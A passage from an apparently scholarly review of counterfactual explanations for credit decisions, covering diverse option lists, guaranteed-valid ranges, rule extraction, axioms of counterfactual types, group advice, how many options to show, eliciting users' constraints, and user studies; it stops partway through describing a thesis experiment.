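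The same list can be diverse under one of these definitions but not under another. "An income of 42, or of 52" is diverse in its values but not in its actions, since both options mean earning more. "Four and a half years in your job, or an income of 36 with a debt of 2" is diverse in its actions and also in its criteria, since one option changes a single feature and the other spreads the change over two.

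Each definition also rests on an assumption about what the recipient needs. Offering different actions suits someone whose circumstances the lender does not know, while varying the criteria suits someone who has a preference, such as one big change over several small ones, but could not have put it into numbers beforehand. Laugel and colleagues add that recipients must be able to see the difference between options. People can easily tell one change from three, but not whether one option is more typical of the bank's past customers than another, so varying that criterion doesn't help them choose.

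Laugel and colleagues direct their strongest criticism at the most common definition of diversity, which is based on distance between feature values. They argue that distant values meet no need that users have expressed, except when they happen to produce different actions. An engineer checking a model for faults is an exception, and may well want to know how it behaves at scattered points. For a refused applicant, their argument seems right to me, but it rests on reasoning about design, and they call for user studies to test it.

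Many methods let the user choose the number of options, but Laugel and colleagues observe that asking for more often produces near-copies, because the model allows only a limited number of distinct routes. Some methods have no rule for diversity and instead run a partly random search several times, which may return much the same answer each time.

### Ranges that work throughout

Every item on a list is an exact target. A search for the smallest change stops right at the threshold, so a recipient who misses any of the targets slightly may be refused again. Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) argue in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* that a longer list doesn't solve this problem. They would replace "a salary of $50,000" with "a salary anywhere between $50,000 and $54,200".

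The limits of a region counterfactual form a box. For the lender's applicant, one valid box is an income of 42 to 50, at least two years in the job and a debt of at most 5. It is valid because even the worst combination, an income of 42, two years in the job and a debt of 5, scores 42 + 8 − 10 = 40.

A box stretched over all the items in a list can include the application that the lender refused. The three single changes would give a box with an income of 32 to 42, a tenure of 2 to 4.5 years and a debt of 0 to 5. The refused application, with an income of 32, a tenure of 2 years and a debt of 5, falls inside this box, so the advice would imply that the applicant already qualifies.

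Spot checks might not reveal the error, because five out of six combinations score 40 or more if we pick them evenly from this box. The failures all lie in the corner nearest to her present situation, where she is most likely to end up if she makes small improvements. A high average success rate therefore doesn't guarantee that the changes she makes will be enough.

Maragno and colleagues find valid boxes by alternating between two searches. The first proposes the closest centre for a box of a given size, and the second looks for the point in that box that the model rejects most clearly. If it finds one, the program adds it to a list of cases the next proposal must handle.

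Suppose the applicant can only raise her income, and wants room for her income to vary by 2 and her debt by 1 either way. The program first proposes a centre with an income of 42 and a debt of 5. The other search finds that the corner with an income of 40 and a debt of 6 scores only 36. The next proposal must still reach the required score if income is 2 lower and debt 1 higher, so its centre moves to an income of 46. The worst corner now has an income of 44 and a debt of 6, which scores 44 + 8 − 12 = 40, and the program stops. She can aim for any income from 44 to 48 with any debt from 4 to 6. Without this room for error, an income of 42 would have been enough with her debt at 5. Larger boxes generally lie further from the applicant's current position.

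The method works for decision trees, large collections of trees and a common kind of neural network. Maragno and colleagues prove that it finishes and that every point in the box passes, up to a small tolerance that the user sets. The proof requires a model whose output has no sudden jumps. A tree's output does jump, so they replace it with a continuous function that gives the same decisions, except possibly exactly on a boundary. They also hold categories, such as type of employment, fixed. The guarantee applies only to the current model. The researchers construct a case in which a slight change to the model's weights makes the centre of a valid box fail, however large the box is.

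In a model built from trees, each question, such as "is income over 40?", splits the possible applications in two. Together, the questions divide them into boxes within which the decision never changes. *FACET* uses this type of model to produce regions in which it guarantees the desired outcome. In a demonstration, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues let users compare several regions for a loan application and work out a plan that suits them. VanNostrand, Kanellis and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Report for ACM SIGMOD 2024 Paper*, repeated the experiments on quality, speed and robustness and got nearly identical results.

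*Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) makes the search much faster by first converting a collection of trees into an equivalent set of boxes, each labelled with its decision. To explain a refusal, the program looks up the nearest box with a different label, which takes milliseconds and finds the closest possible counterfactual. It returns a point on the edge of that box, but every point in the box gets the same decision, so the map could in principle also supply ranges.

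### Rules taken from a simpler model

Some methods get their rules from an imitation of the model. The best known is LORE, which *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) introduced. It works in four steps:

1. The program invents many cases similar to the recipient's, aiming for a mixture of favourable and unfavourable decisions.
2. It asks the real model for its decision on each.
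3. It fits a small decision tree to the results.
4. It reads off the branch that leads to the recipient's refusal, and the branches that lead to approval with the fewest changes.

The approving branches become counterfactual rules, such as "income over 41 and debt of 5 or less". These rules are short, cover many combinations and can be produced without knowing how the real model works. However, they describe the small tree, and the real model may decide differently. If the lender's applicant followed this rule by reaching an income of 41.5, she would score 39.5 and be refused. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) accordingly describes the rules as changes that "may lead to a different outcome".

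VanNostrand and colleagues list LORE and LEWIS among the region methods that do not guarantee validity. The original version of a third method, RFOCSE, can guarantee it but takes too long on realistically sized collections of trees, and the faster version does not guarantee it. They chose FACET for their user study because it is fast and guarantees validity.

A single box may also leave out good alternatives elsewhere. *Local and Regional Counterfactual Rules* (2022) describes a method that joins neighbouring boxes into the largest one it can find. The favourable boxes do not always touch, so a recipient may get several separate rules, in effect a list of ranges. The method can also produce rules for a group of similar people.

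### Five types of counterfactual

Lists, ranges and rules differ in form, but Amgoud and Cooper ask the more basic question of what a counterfactual guarantees. They start from nine axioms, or properties one might want from a method. "Case" here means a complete set of feature values.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Success | Every case gets at least one explanation. |
| Non-Triviality | No explanation is empty. |
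| Equivalence | Cases with the same decision get the same explanations. |
| Feasibility | The explanation names only values that the case has. |
| Coreness | It names only values shared by all cases with that decision. |
| Sceptical Validity | The decision changes whatever replaces the named values. |
| Novelty | The explanation names only values that the case lacks. |
| Strong Validity | Every case with the named values gets a different decision. |
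| Weak Validity | Putting the named values into this case changes its decision. |

Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can satisfy all nine axioms, and identify seven impossible combinations. The compatible axioms define five types of counterfactual. The axiom they call "Feasibility" is not about whether a recipient can make a change.

Their running example is a program that decides where to take a friend, based on the temperature and the friend's favourite activity:

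| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Beach | Beach | Beach |
| Mild | Mountain | Cinema | Cinema |
| Freezing | Cinema | Cinema | Mountain |

Suppose it is hot, the friend likes climbing and the program chooses the beach. "If it had not been hot, the decision would have been different" is true, because every beach trip in the table happens on a hot day. Amgoud and Cooper call such an explanation a necessary reason. It is compact because one statement covers both mild and freezing weather, and it would be no longer if there were twenty other kinds of weather. It is also global, meaning that it holds for every beach decision.

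The program chooses the mountain on a mild day with a friend who likes climbing. No value is common to all mountain trips, so there is no global necessary reason. There are two local ones, because any other temperature would have changed the decision with this friend, and any other activity would have changed it on this day.

Now suppose it is freezing and the friend likes reading, so the program chooses the cinema. Hot weather would have changed the decision, but mild weather would not. Liking skiing instead of reading would have changed it, but liking climbing would not. Changing both the weather and the hobby might not change it either, because the program also chooses the cinema for a skier on a mild day. This decision therefore has no necessary reason of either kind. It illustrates one of the impossibility results, that no method can explain every case while naming only values that the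 case has and guaranteeing that any replacement will change the decision.

For such cases we need a sufficient reason, which is a set of values that would have led to a different decision. Amgoud and Cooper distinguish these reasons by how much they guarantee. "If the friend had liked skiing" is a credulous sufficient reason, because it would change the decision on this freezing day but not on a mild one. "If it had been hot" is a sceptical sufficient reason, because it rules out the cinema whatever the friend likes. The fifth type, the global sufficient reason, gives the same guarantee as a sceptical one but may also include values that the case already has.

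For the lender's applicant, "an income of 42" is a credulous reason. It works only while her tenure and debt stay the same, which is why she was refused again when she moved to a new job at that salary. "An income of 40 and no debt" is a sceptical reason, because she would be approved at any tenure. It is safer but requires two changes instead of one. A valid box comes closest to a global sufficient reason, because it includes what must stay true, such as two years in the job, as well as what must change.

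Nearly all existing methods produce only credulous reasons, because they look for the nearest case with a different decision and report how it differs. A credulous reason always exists if the model gives more than one decision, and checking it takes only one run of the model. Checking a sceptical reason may require ruling out an enormous number of other cases. A longer list of credulous reasons adds routes to a better outcome but doesn't make any of them more reliable when other circumstances change.

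They conclude that necessary reasons suit people best when they exist, citing psychological research that people prefer short explanations. They did not test this on users. Necessary reasons are also unlikely to help with decisions that depend on amounts of money. "If your income had not been 32" would be a necessary reason only if every other income led to approval, and an income of 33 would not. Necessary reasons work for features with a few categories, or for a single decisive condition.

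### One set of advice for everybody

Another impossibility result is that no method can always give everyone with the same decision the same non-empty explanation while naming only values that each of them lacks. For example, "Clear your debt" names a value that one refused applicant lacks, but it is useless to another who has no debt. Common advice for all of them will therefore suit some better than others.

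*GLANCE* (Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues, 2024) treats choosing a set of actions as a problem with three competing aims. The set should be small enough for people to understand, the actions should require little effort, and they should be effective, meaning that as many refused people as possible can get the favourable decision by taking one of them.

Suppose the lender has also refused a second applicant, who is 6 points short and has no debt, and that the first applicant, who is 10 points short, would find it easier to repay 5 than to earn 10 more. "Repay 5" would then help only the first applicant. "Earn 10 more" would help both, but it is harder than necessary for the first, and the second needs only 6. Giving each applicant a separate action would serve both better but make the list longer. With thousands of applicants, a list of the best action for each would be too long to read.

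The best shared action may be a compromise that isn't the best for any individual, as Kavouras and colleagues show with a similar example. Working out the best advice for each person and keeping the most popular items can therefore miss it. Their program first sorts refused people into many small groups and generates several different actions for the typical member of each. It then repeatedly merges pairs of groups whose members are similar or would benefit from similar actions, until the desired number of groups remains. For each remaining group, it picks the action that works for the most people. A second version builds a decision tree with one action per branch and lets a policymaker choose which features divide the groups.

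Kavouras and colleagues compared both versions of GLANCE with five other methods on five datasets and three kinds of model, allowing four actions each time. The first version gave between 95% and 100% of refused people an action that worked. Another method, Fast AReS, had very low costs, usually close to 1 on their scale, but helped only 6% to 75% of people. Costs are averaged over only the people who succeed, so a method can have a low average cost because it helps only those who were nearly approved anyway. On one home-credit dataset, Fast AReS helped 12% of people at an average cost of about 1, while GLANCE's first version helped almost everyone at an average cost of about 11.

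In 39 of 72 comparisons, GLANCE's first version was at least as good as its rival on both cost and effectiveness and better on one of them. The rival beat it in this sense only once. In the other 32, the two methods tied or one had a lower cost and the other was more effective, so the choice depends on how a lender or regulator weighs cost against effectiveness. Even with a success rate of 95%, none of the four pieces of advice works for one refused person in twenty. A bank could use such a summary to see what applicants generally need for its model to approve them, but it would still have to check the advice against each person's record before sending it.

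## When is a further option worth having?

A lender rarely knows which changes a refused applicant can make, so a second option is useful in case the first is impossible for her. But she has to read each added option and compare it with the others, so at some point the effort of considering another will outweigh its likely benefit.

### The chance that at least one option fits

Suppose that each option has a 0.4 chance of being feasible for the recipient, and that these chances are independent, so an obstacle to one option makes no difference to the others. Each option then has a 0.6 chance of being useless to her, and for a list of k options

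chance that at least one is feasible = 1 − 0.6^k

Suppose also that reading and weighing an option costs her a tenth of what the favourable decision is worth to her.

| Options | Chance that at least one is feasible | Added by the last option | Chance minus cost of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.47 |

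The third option adds 0.14 and reading it takes away 0.1, so it is worth having. The fourth adds only 0.09, so it is not. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real group of applicants, and the best number of options depends heavily on them. For a mortgage, reading one more sentence might take away only a thousandth of the benefit, in which case the list should have twelve options.

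The best number of options also depends on how likely each one is to fit. If that chance is p, a second option adds p × (1 − p) to the chance that at least one fits. This gain is greatest when p is 0.5, which is when the lender is least sure about the first option. If the first option suits 95% of applicants, a second can help at most the other 5%. If hardly anyone can use any of the options, another one is unlikely to help either.

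The assumption of independence matters even more. "An income of 42", "an income of 43" and "a promotion" all fail for someone who cannot earn more. If feasibility is perfectly correlated, the chance stays at 0.40 however long the list is, and every option after the first wastes the applicant's time. Partial correlation also makes further options less valuable. If the options are either all feasible or all infeasible for half of applicants, and independent for the other half, two options give a chance of 0.52 and three give 0.59. The second is then barely worth reading, and the third is not worth reading.

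Options can also complement each other by suiting different people. Applicants with savings can repay a debt, and those with free evenings can work extra shifts. If no applicant had both, and each option suited 40% of applicants, the two together would suit 80%. A good list therefore contains options with different obstacles, a difference that the usual measures of diversity capture only roughly.

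### The cheapest of several options

Many options are possible but burdensome, so we can also ask how much a longer list reduces the burden. Suppose that the cost of each option to the recipient is independent of the others and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A single option then costs her 0.5 on average. With k options, the chance that all of them cost more than some amount t is (1 − t)^k. Adding this up over every t from 0 to 1 gives

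expected cost of the cheapest option = 1/(k + 1)

Suppose the effort each option requires is independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The expected effort for the easiest option is then 0.50 with one option, 0.33 with two, 0.25 with three and 0.20 with four. The second option reduces expected effort by 0.17, the third by 0.08 and the fourth by 0.05. If reading an option takes 0.1 on the same scale, the list should stop at two. If the options' efforts are perfectly correlated, the expected effort stays at 0.50 and the list should stop at one.

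Even this overstates the value of a real list, because it assumes that later options are as good on average as the first. A sensible lender puts the most promising option first. Suppose the first option costs between 0 and 1 as before, but the second costs between 0.5 and 1.5. The cheaper of the two then costs 0.48 on average, only 0.02 less than the first alone. In an extreme case, the credit lists described earlier ended with an option that required thirteen changes.

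The formula also assumes that the recipient can tell which option is easiest for her. If she picked one at random, its difficulty would average 0.5 however long the list was. An applicant who doesn't know how long a promotion takes, or what borrowing from a relative would involve, gains less from a choice than the formula implies.

### Choosing options for someone whose costs are unknown

Yadav, Hase and Bansal (2021), in *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions*, turned this kind of reasoning into a method. They assume that every person has a hidden cost function. It gives each change in each feature a cost between 0 (no effort) and 1 (as hard as possible), or an infinite cost if the person cannot make the change at all. The cost of an option is the sum of the costs of its changes. Since the program does not know the person's cost function, it invents a large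 number of plausible ones, finds the cheapest option in a set under each, and averages the results:

expected minimum cost = average, over the invented cost functions, of the cost of the cheapest option in the set

It then searches for the set with the lowest value. A small example shows why it matters that only the cheapest option counts. Imagine that half of all applicants have savings and half have spare time:

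| Option | Cost to someone with savings | Cost to someone with spare time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repay the debt | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Work extra shifts | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Do some of each | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A program that ranked options by average cost would recommend the compromise, which has a cost of 0.4 for everyone. The pair with the lowest expected minimum cost is repaying the debt and working extra shifts, which gives everyone an option with a cost of 0.1. Each of these options is poor for half the applicants, but that does no harm because they can choose the other one.

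To invent a cost function, the program randomly chooses which features the person is willing to change and how much she prefers changing one to another. It then bases the cost of each change on the number of steps involved, such as from high school to a bachelor's degree to a master's, and on how far the change moves her relative to other people.

Yadav and colleagues tested the method on census data about income and court data about bail, with ten options per person. They also simulated the recipients, and counted a person as satisfied if her lowest-cost option had a total cost below 1. The better of their two versions satisfied 76% of people in the income data and 84% in the bail data. The next-best method, which Ustun and colleagues developed for their flipsets, satisfied 50% and 66%. DiCE satisfied 2% and less than 1%, partly because of the test's design. Each simulated person refused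 to change some features, and DiCE, which had no information about which ones, typically changed more than half of all features.

The experiment also showed that a more varied set of options is not always more useful. When Yadav and colleagues optimized an ordinary search for diversity, it produced the most diverse sets in that comparison but satisfied none of the simulated people. When they optimized the same search for expected minimum cost, it satisfied about half of the simulated people with less diverse sets.

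They then varied the length of the list from 1 to 30 for a sample of 100 people. The share of satisfied people kept rising, but three to ten options were enough to bring it close to the maximum. The calculations above show the same diminishing returns. However, the simulation assumes that reading more options takes no effort, so it doesn't show how long a list should be.

Simulated preferences can also be strange. For one invented man of 24, the easiest way to a prediction of high income was to acquire a capital loss, which no adviser would suggest. It had a difficulty score of 0.009 because the random draw had given him a strong preference for changing that feature. As a check, three research assistants with a background in computer science looked at 100 invented people and imagined having their preferences. They preferred the new method's recommendations in 57% of cases and those of the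 method by Ustun and colleagues in 25%. This is evidence about which method makes better use of known preferences, but we can learn little from it about how many options a real applicant would want.

### Does more choice put people off?

The calculations assume that each option adds the same burden of reading. A long list might do more harm than that if it made people anxious about choosing wrongly or led them to give up. Psychologists call this choice overload, and designers often cite it as a reason to keep lists short.

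The evidence for choice overload as a general effect is weak. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, pooled 63 experimental conditions from 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. Some experiments found that people with more options were less satisfied or less willing to choose, while others found the opposite. The average effect was virtually zero, although results varied considerably between studies. Scheibehenne and colleagues identified several conditions that may be necessary for choice overload, but none that reliably produces it. More choice tended to help people who already had clear preferences.

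That last condition is the most relevant to a refused applicant. Someone who knows that she has savings and hates debt can scan ten options and stop at the one about repayment, but someone who has never thought about how lenders score her may find the same ten hard to compare. However, the review was about consumer choice, and an applicant who needs a loan has a stronger reason to persist than a shopper does. The review doesn't justify a fixed limit on the number of options, and it certainly doesn't justify cutting a list from three to one. Thirty would still be too many, because of the time it takes to read them.

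### Options that share their first steps

So far, we have assumed that the applicant knows which options she can manage when she chooses between them. In practice, she may find out only by trying. She might apply for a promotion and not get it, or start saving and then have to replace her car.

This can make a second option worthless. Suppose again that each of two options has an independent 0.4 chance of working out, but she learns whether an option will work only after starting it. If starting one rules out the other, her chance of success is 0.4 whichever she picks, so the second option adds nothing. If both options begin with the same step and the obstacles appear only after it, she can take that step, see whether either option is open and continue, which gives her a 0.64 chance of success.

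Sokol, Small and Xuan (2023), in *Navigating Explanatory Multiverse Through Counterfactual Path Geometry*, build this idea into the choice of counterfactuals. Their "explanatory multiverse" is the collection of all the routes by which a person could reach the favourable decision, including the steps along the way. They compare routes by three properties:

- *Agency* is the number of different destinations still open to the person at a given step.
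- *Loss of opportunity* is the share of destinations that a step puts out of reach unless she turns back.
- *Choice complexity* reflects how early she has to commit herself. It is lower when routes stay together for longer before they divide.

One paper gives the example of a loan applicant who could qualify by taking a full-time job or by going into higher education, where taking the job rules out the degree. The paper recommends starting with actions that many routes share. It defines a single score, opportunity potential, that measures how far progress along one route is also progress along another.

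This could change the advice to the lender's applicant, who has an income of 32, two years in her job and a debt of 5. If she repays 3, her score rises from 30 to 36. She then needs 4 more points, and can get them by repaying the other 2, earning 4 more, or staying in her job for another year. She can choose between these after making the first repayment. Moving to a better-paid job is a much riskier first step, because she would lose the points for her two years of tenure.

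The lender could therefore write, "Start by repaying 3. After that, any one of these three changes would be enough." Unlike a list of final figures, this shows which step is safe to take first, and it takes no longer to read.

Sokol and colleagues note that keeping several options open can make the whole route longer than going directly to any one of them. The longer route is worthwhile only if the applicant expects to learn something on the way. If she is certain that she will never earn more and has nothing to repay with, she should wait, and a first step shared by several options is of no use to her. Sokol and colleagues tested their approach on credit records and images of handwritten digits, not with people receiving explanations. They also worry that too many routes would overwhelm people, so they merge similar routes and discard others before showing any.

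### Asking first and giving one option

A lender sends a longer list because it doesn't know which options the recipient can manage, but it could find out more by asking her. Suppose there are four possible options, each with an independent 0.4 chance of being feasible. If the lender asks which of them she can manage and sends her one that fits, she has a 0.87 chance of getting a usable option and reads only one. Subtracting 0.1 for the effort of reading it leaves 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the best list. Asking is therefore better if the effort of giving all four answers is less than 0.29, or about 0.07 each.

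The advantage grows with the number of possible options. A few answers about income, savings and time can rule out hundreds of combinations that nobody would read. But the calculation depends on her answering correctly and the program using her answers well.

Budde and colleagues studied the effect of accounting for people's limits when generating counterfactual explanations. People first sort the features into those they can change and those they cannot. They may then rank the changeable features by difficulty or give each a score. The researchers had no data on real preferences, so they simulated them, mostly on partly artificial loan records with four changeable features: income, savings, loan duration and loan size.

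They used a solver with full knowledge of how the features affect one another, and allowed it to recommend only realistic profiles. Its success rate fell steeply as people ruled out more features:

| Features that each person can change | Share of people with a valid recommendation |
|---|---|
| 4 | 96% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 2 | 54% |
| 1 | 22% |

A faster solver based on neural networks still found a valid recommendation for 84% of people who could change only one feature. But only 26% of its recommended profiles passed the realism test, so many of these people would have received a target that hardly anyone in their position reaches.

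These results show a limit of both approaches. If a person can change only one feature, and no realistic change to it is enough, a tailored search will find nothing and a list of ten options will include none she can use. She would learn this from the search, but with the list she might spend a year on an option that was never open to her and blame herself when she failed.

Budde and colleagues also found that the form of the question matters. When simulated people only ranked the features by difficulty, the first solver still succeeded for 96% of them. However, with the simplest method of converting ranks into difficulty scores, it recommended that 44% of them change a feature they had ranked as hardest, compared with 61% when it ignored the rankings. This is acceptable if the change is merely unpleasant, but someone whose income is fixed needs to be able to answer "impossible". If she can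 only rank income as hardest to change, the program may still recommend a raise.

### Experiments with tools that take users' input

*GAM Coach* (Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that combines a list with questions. It shows five plans for getting a loan. The user can then say how hard it would be to change each feature, set a range of acceptable values, limit the number of features in a plan, and ask for five more plans. The tool works with a type of model that adds up a score for each feature and for some pairs of features, so it can respond while the user waits.

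One study recruited 50 online workers to play rejected loan applicants, and analysed the 41 who passed a quiz on how to use its plan-generating tool. Of these, 33 chose plans the tool had fitted to their stated preferences, and 8 chose from its default plans. A typical participant saw about 15 plans, and participants took 8 minutes and 38 seconds on average to find one that satisfied them. The chosen plans changed only about two features each.

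The participants' settings confirm that a lender cannot guess what suits an applicant. Participants had set the loan amount as "very easy to change" for six of the plans they chose, and as "impossible to change" for nine. One participant complained about advice to earn more, saying "My income is fixed."

But the study had no control group, so the 33 to 8 split does not show that tailoring beats a longer list. Participants who adjusted the settings also saw more plans, and some might have found a satisfactory one among 15 generic plans. The tutorial had also just taught them to use the settings. The 8 minutes would be a trivial amount of time to spend on a large loan but unreasonable for a small purchase on credit.

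A comparison with an untailored list would be more conclusive, but Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) do not provide one in *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, although their experiment appears to. They compared DiCE with their own method, UFCE (User Feedback-based Counterfactual Explanation). Participants played a game in which they fed leaves from five plants to an imaginary creature. They had a limited budget, and only three of the plants affected the creature's health. One group got no explanations. The other two set ranges for the number of leaves and received suggestions from either UFCE or DiCE. The researchers analysed data from 70 of the 101 participants: 24 in the control group, 20 with UFCE and 26 with DiCE.

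Participants who used UFCE scored higher in the game than those who used DiCE, who scored higher than the control group. UFCE users also rated their suggestions as more actionable. They were no better than DiCE users at identifying which plants mattered, and the two groups did not differ significantly when asked directly how satisfying the suggestions were. Both groups set ranges, so the experiment compared two ways of using people's input and could not show whether input helps. UFCE first works out which features most influence the outcome, then searches near the user's situation and within their limits. DiCE users more often changed the two plants that had no effect, which suggests that a program can collect useful input and still use it poorly.

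Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, describe that study as showing that explanations with user feedback worked better than explanations without it, but the study did not make that comparison. Their own experiment did isolate the effect of giving users control. They gave 64 students of technical subjects half an hour to work out how a model made its decisions. All of the students could generate as many sets of ten counterfactuals as they liked. The program's settings stayed fixed for one group and varied at random for another, while the third group used sliders to choose which features the counterfactuals should change or leave alone.

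The students with sliders explored more than those with fixed settings, but understood the model no better. All three groups averaged between 7.4 and 7.7 out of 10 on a test of understanding, and they were about equally satisfied. The students with sliders found the task more frustrating than either of the other groups did. Compared with the fixed-settings group, they also found it more mentally demanding and rated their own understanding lower. The features were called A to E and had no meaning, so the students had no personal circumstances to tell the program about, and the experiment could not test the benefit of tailored advice. It does show that using the controls takes effort, which is a drawback of asking people about their circumstances, just as the effort of reading is a drawback of giving them a list.

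### What people have to disclose, and what they don't yet know

A list of options gives the applicant more privacy. She can read "an income of 42, or no debt, or 4.5 years in your job" at home and dismiss two of the options without telling anyone why. To get a single option that fits her, she has to say that she cannot earn more or has nothing to repay with, and the reason may be an illness, a pregnancy or a relative who depends on her.

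Budde and colleagues assume that people will answer truthfully, because false answers would lead to advice that doesn't suit them. This is reasonable if the lender uses the answers only to give advice. But an applicant may not want the lender to know that she considers her income fixed, because the same lender will judge her next application. People also have less reason to be truthful if their answers bring other benefits. Budde and colleagues suggest that governments could help people who have no feasible option, and acknowledge that people might then exaggerate their constraints.

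Applicants hold back ordinary facts as well. Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2026), in *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse*, describe someone who applies for credit with only the basic information because she is concerned about privacy, lacks time or finds the rest hard to gather. After a refusal, she reveals more, one item at a time, until the lender can give her useful advice. Their method chooses the next item by weighing how much it would add to the explanation against the burden on her of providing it. It also estimates how reliable the advice is at each stage, which helps her decide whether to act on it or disclose more. In tests on seven financial and medical datasets, the method needed substantially fewer items than earlier methods for about the same accuracy.

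That method collects facts for the model to use, but a lender asking about an applicant's constraints should also ask only questions whose answers could change its advice. If every option open to her involves earning more, the lender should ask whether she can, and has no reason to ask about her savings.

Some applicants could not give a useful answer even if they wanted to. Yadav and colleagues accept that people may find it hard to put their own costs into numbers. In the GAM Coach study, 88% of the participants who set a feature's acceptable range immediately changed it again, as did 28% of those who set a feature's difficulty. Wang and colleagues attribute this to people learning how the settings worked. Participants may also have found out what they wanted only when they saw what their first settings produced.

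The participants' use of the tool's "what if" function supports the same conclusion. Without being told to, 32 of the 41 tried out hypothetical values, mostly for features that the plans on the screen did not change. They then stated a preference for half of the features they had explored and 14% of those they had not. One participant rejected a plan because they were "not exactly sure what credit utilization is". If these people had been given a questionnaire before seeing any options, they would have had to rate the difficulty of changes they had not yet thought about or did not understand.

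For such people, a few concrete options may be the best way of asking. Budde and colleagues propose starting with what a person does know, such as which features she cannot change, and refining the advice after she has seen some recommendations. They warn that a long exchange would tire people and expose more of their private lives. But even a short one changes how many options are worth showing. Suppose that one or two questions about what the applicant cannot do raise the chance that each remaining option is feasible from 0.4 to 0.8, still independently. The first option then gives a 0.80 chance of a feasible option, the second adds 0.16 and the third only 0.03. If an option must add more than 0.1 to be worth reading, the lender should now send two options instead of three, with the second included in case the applicant didn't think to mention something.

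## Do people understand more when shown several counterfactuals?

Many researchers expect that showing people several counterfactuals will help them understand a model, as well as giving them more ways to a better outcome. If the lender tells the applicant only that an income of 42 would have changed its decision, she learns only that income counts. If it adds that having no debt would also have changed the decision, she learns that debt counts too.

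Two experiments on this question seem to conflict. In one, people who saw eight counterfactuals for each decision did worse than people who saw one. In the other, people who saw 23 did better than people who saw one.

### One, two, four or eight

In *The Effect of Diversity in Counterfactual Machine Learning Explanations*, Tompkins, Singh and Miller varied the number of counterfactuals between groups. The paper is undated, but its newest references are from 2021. They trained a model on FICO's records of home-equity credit applications, which have 23 features. The model adds up weighted features, much as the lender's formula does. They generated the counterfactuals with Russell's method.

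The researchers recruited 251 online workers and kept the 208 who gave sensible answers to an open question. Participants played an intermediary, such as a loan officer, who has to explain the model's decisions to applicants. In the training phase, they studied eight applicants, four approved and four refused. Depending on their group, they saw zero, one, two, four or eight counterfactuals for each applicant. Half of the counterfactuals, those for the approved applicants, described changes that would have led to a refusal.

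Participants then saw eight new applicants without decisions or counterfactuals. For each one, they predicted the model's decision and picked the features they thought mattered most for changing it. Their feature-selection score for an applicant was the average weight, in the model, of the features they picked. The researchers added up these scores over the eight applicants. They also asked everyone who had seen counterfactuals whether seeing more or fewer would have helped them do better.

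| Counterfactuals per applicant | Participants | Feature-selection score | Correct predictions out of 8 | Wanted fewer | Wanted more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | 2.39 | 5.6 | | |
| 1 | 25 | 3.74 | 5.6 | 28% | 24% |
| 2 | 57 | 3.89 | 6.1 | 25% | 30% |
| 4 | 43 | 3.08 | 5.6 | 30% | 16% |
| 8 | 44 | 2.35 | 5.5 | 61% | 11% |

The differences in prediction were not statistically significant. Random guessing would give four correct predictions on average, and the group without counterfactuals got 5.6, presumably because they had already seen the model decide eight cases. Counterfactuals added little to that score, however many were shown.

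Counterfactuals made a much larger difference to feature selection. People who saw one or two did significantly better than people who saw none, and those who saw two also did significantly better than those who saw four. People who saw eight did no better than people who saw none. Tompkins and colleagues say in their abstract that two were better than one, but the difference between those groups was only 0.15 and was not significant. Scores in each of these two groups typically differed from the group's average by about 1.3. Because only 25 people saw one counterfactual, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from a second.

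Tompkins and colleagues suggest that eight counterfactuals overloaded people. This is plausible, since each person in that group had 64 to read over the training phase, and most said they would have preferred fewer. Such overload differs from choice overload, because participants were not choosing an option for themselves.

The scoring may also have contributed to the decline. Suppose one feature has a weight of 0.8 in the model and two others have weights of 0.2. A participant who picks only the first scores 0.8, while one who picks all three scores (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.4, even though all three affect the decision. Because Russell's method bans changes it has already used, later counterfactuals tend to rely on less influential features. A participant who carefully read all eight counterfactuals and picked every feature mentioned could therefore score worse than someone who saw only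 the first. Tompkins and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it is a reason not to attribute the whole decline to confusion.

They also tested whether the diversity of a set mattered. They measured diversity as the share of changed features that only one counterfactual in the set changes. For example, if one counterfactual changes income and debt and another changes debt and job tenure, only one counterfactual changes income and only one changes job tenure, so the score is two out of three, or 0.67. If one changes only income and the other only debt, the score is 1. They classed sets scoring up to 0.67 as low in diversity and sets scoring above 0.8 as high.

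Diversity had no significant effect on either test. Among people who saw two counterfactuals, the average feature-selection score was higher for the less diverse pairs (4.21 compared with 3.61). Among those who saw four, it was higher for the more diverse sets (3.36 compared with 2.81). But as the example shows, a set in the low-diversity group could still contain quite different options, so the result does not show that people learn as much from "an income of 42, or 43" as from "an income of 42, or no debt".

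Neither the number nor the diversity of counterfactuals affected how much participants trusted the model. Most expressed some trust in it regardless of what they saw.

### Twenty-three examples on cards

Bove's doctoral thesis, *Conception et évaluation d'interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique* (2023), reports an experiment in which a much longer list helped. Bove recruited 112 people with little knowledge of AI or finance for a laboratory study in Paris, and analysed the answers of 109. They all read about Swann, a 26-year-old freelance graphic designer who applies for a loan to furnish an apartment. A model predicts that Swann is not solvent enough.

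The model used 20 features from a set of German credit records. DiCE generated 23 counterfactuals for Swann, each of which changed no more than two features. Bove divided the participants into three groups:

- One group saw a single counterfactual on a card.
- Another saw all 23, each on its own card, in a grid.
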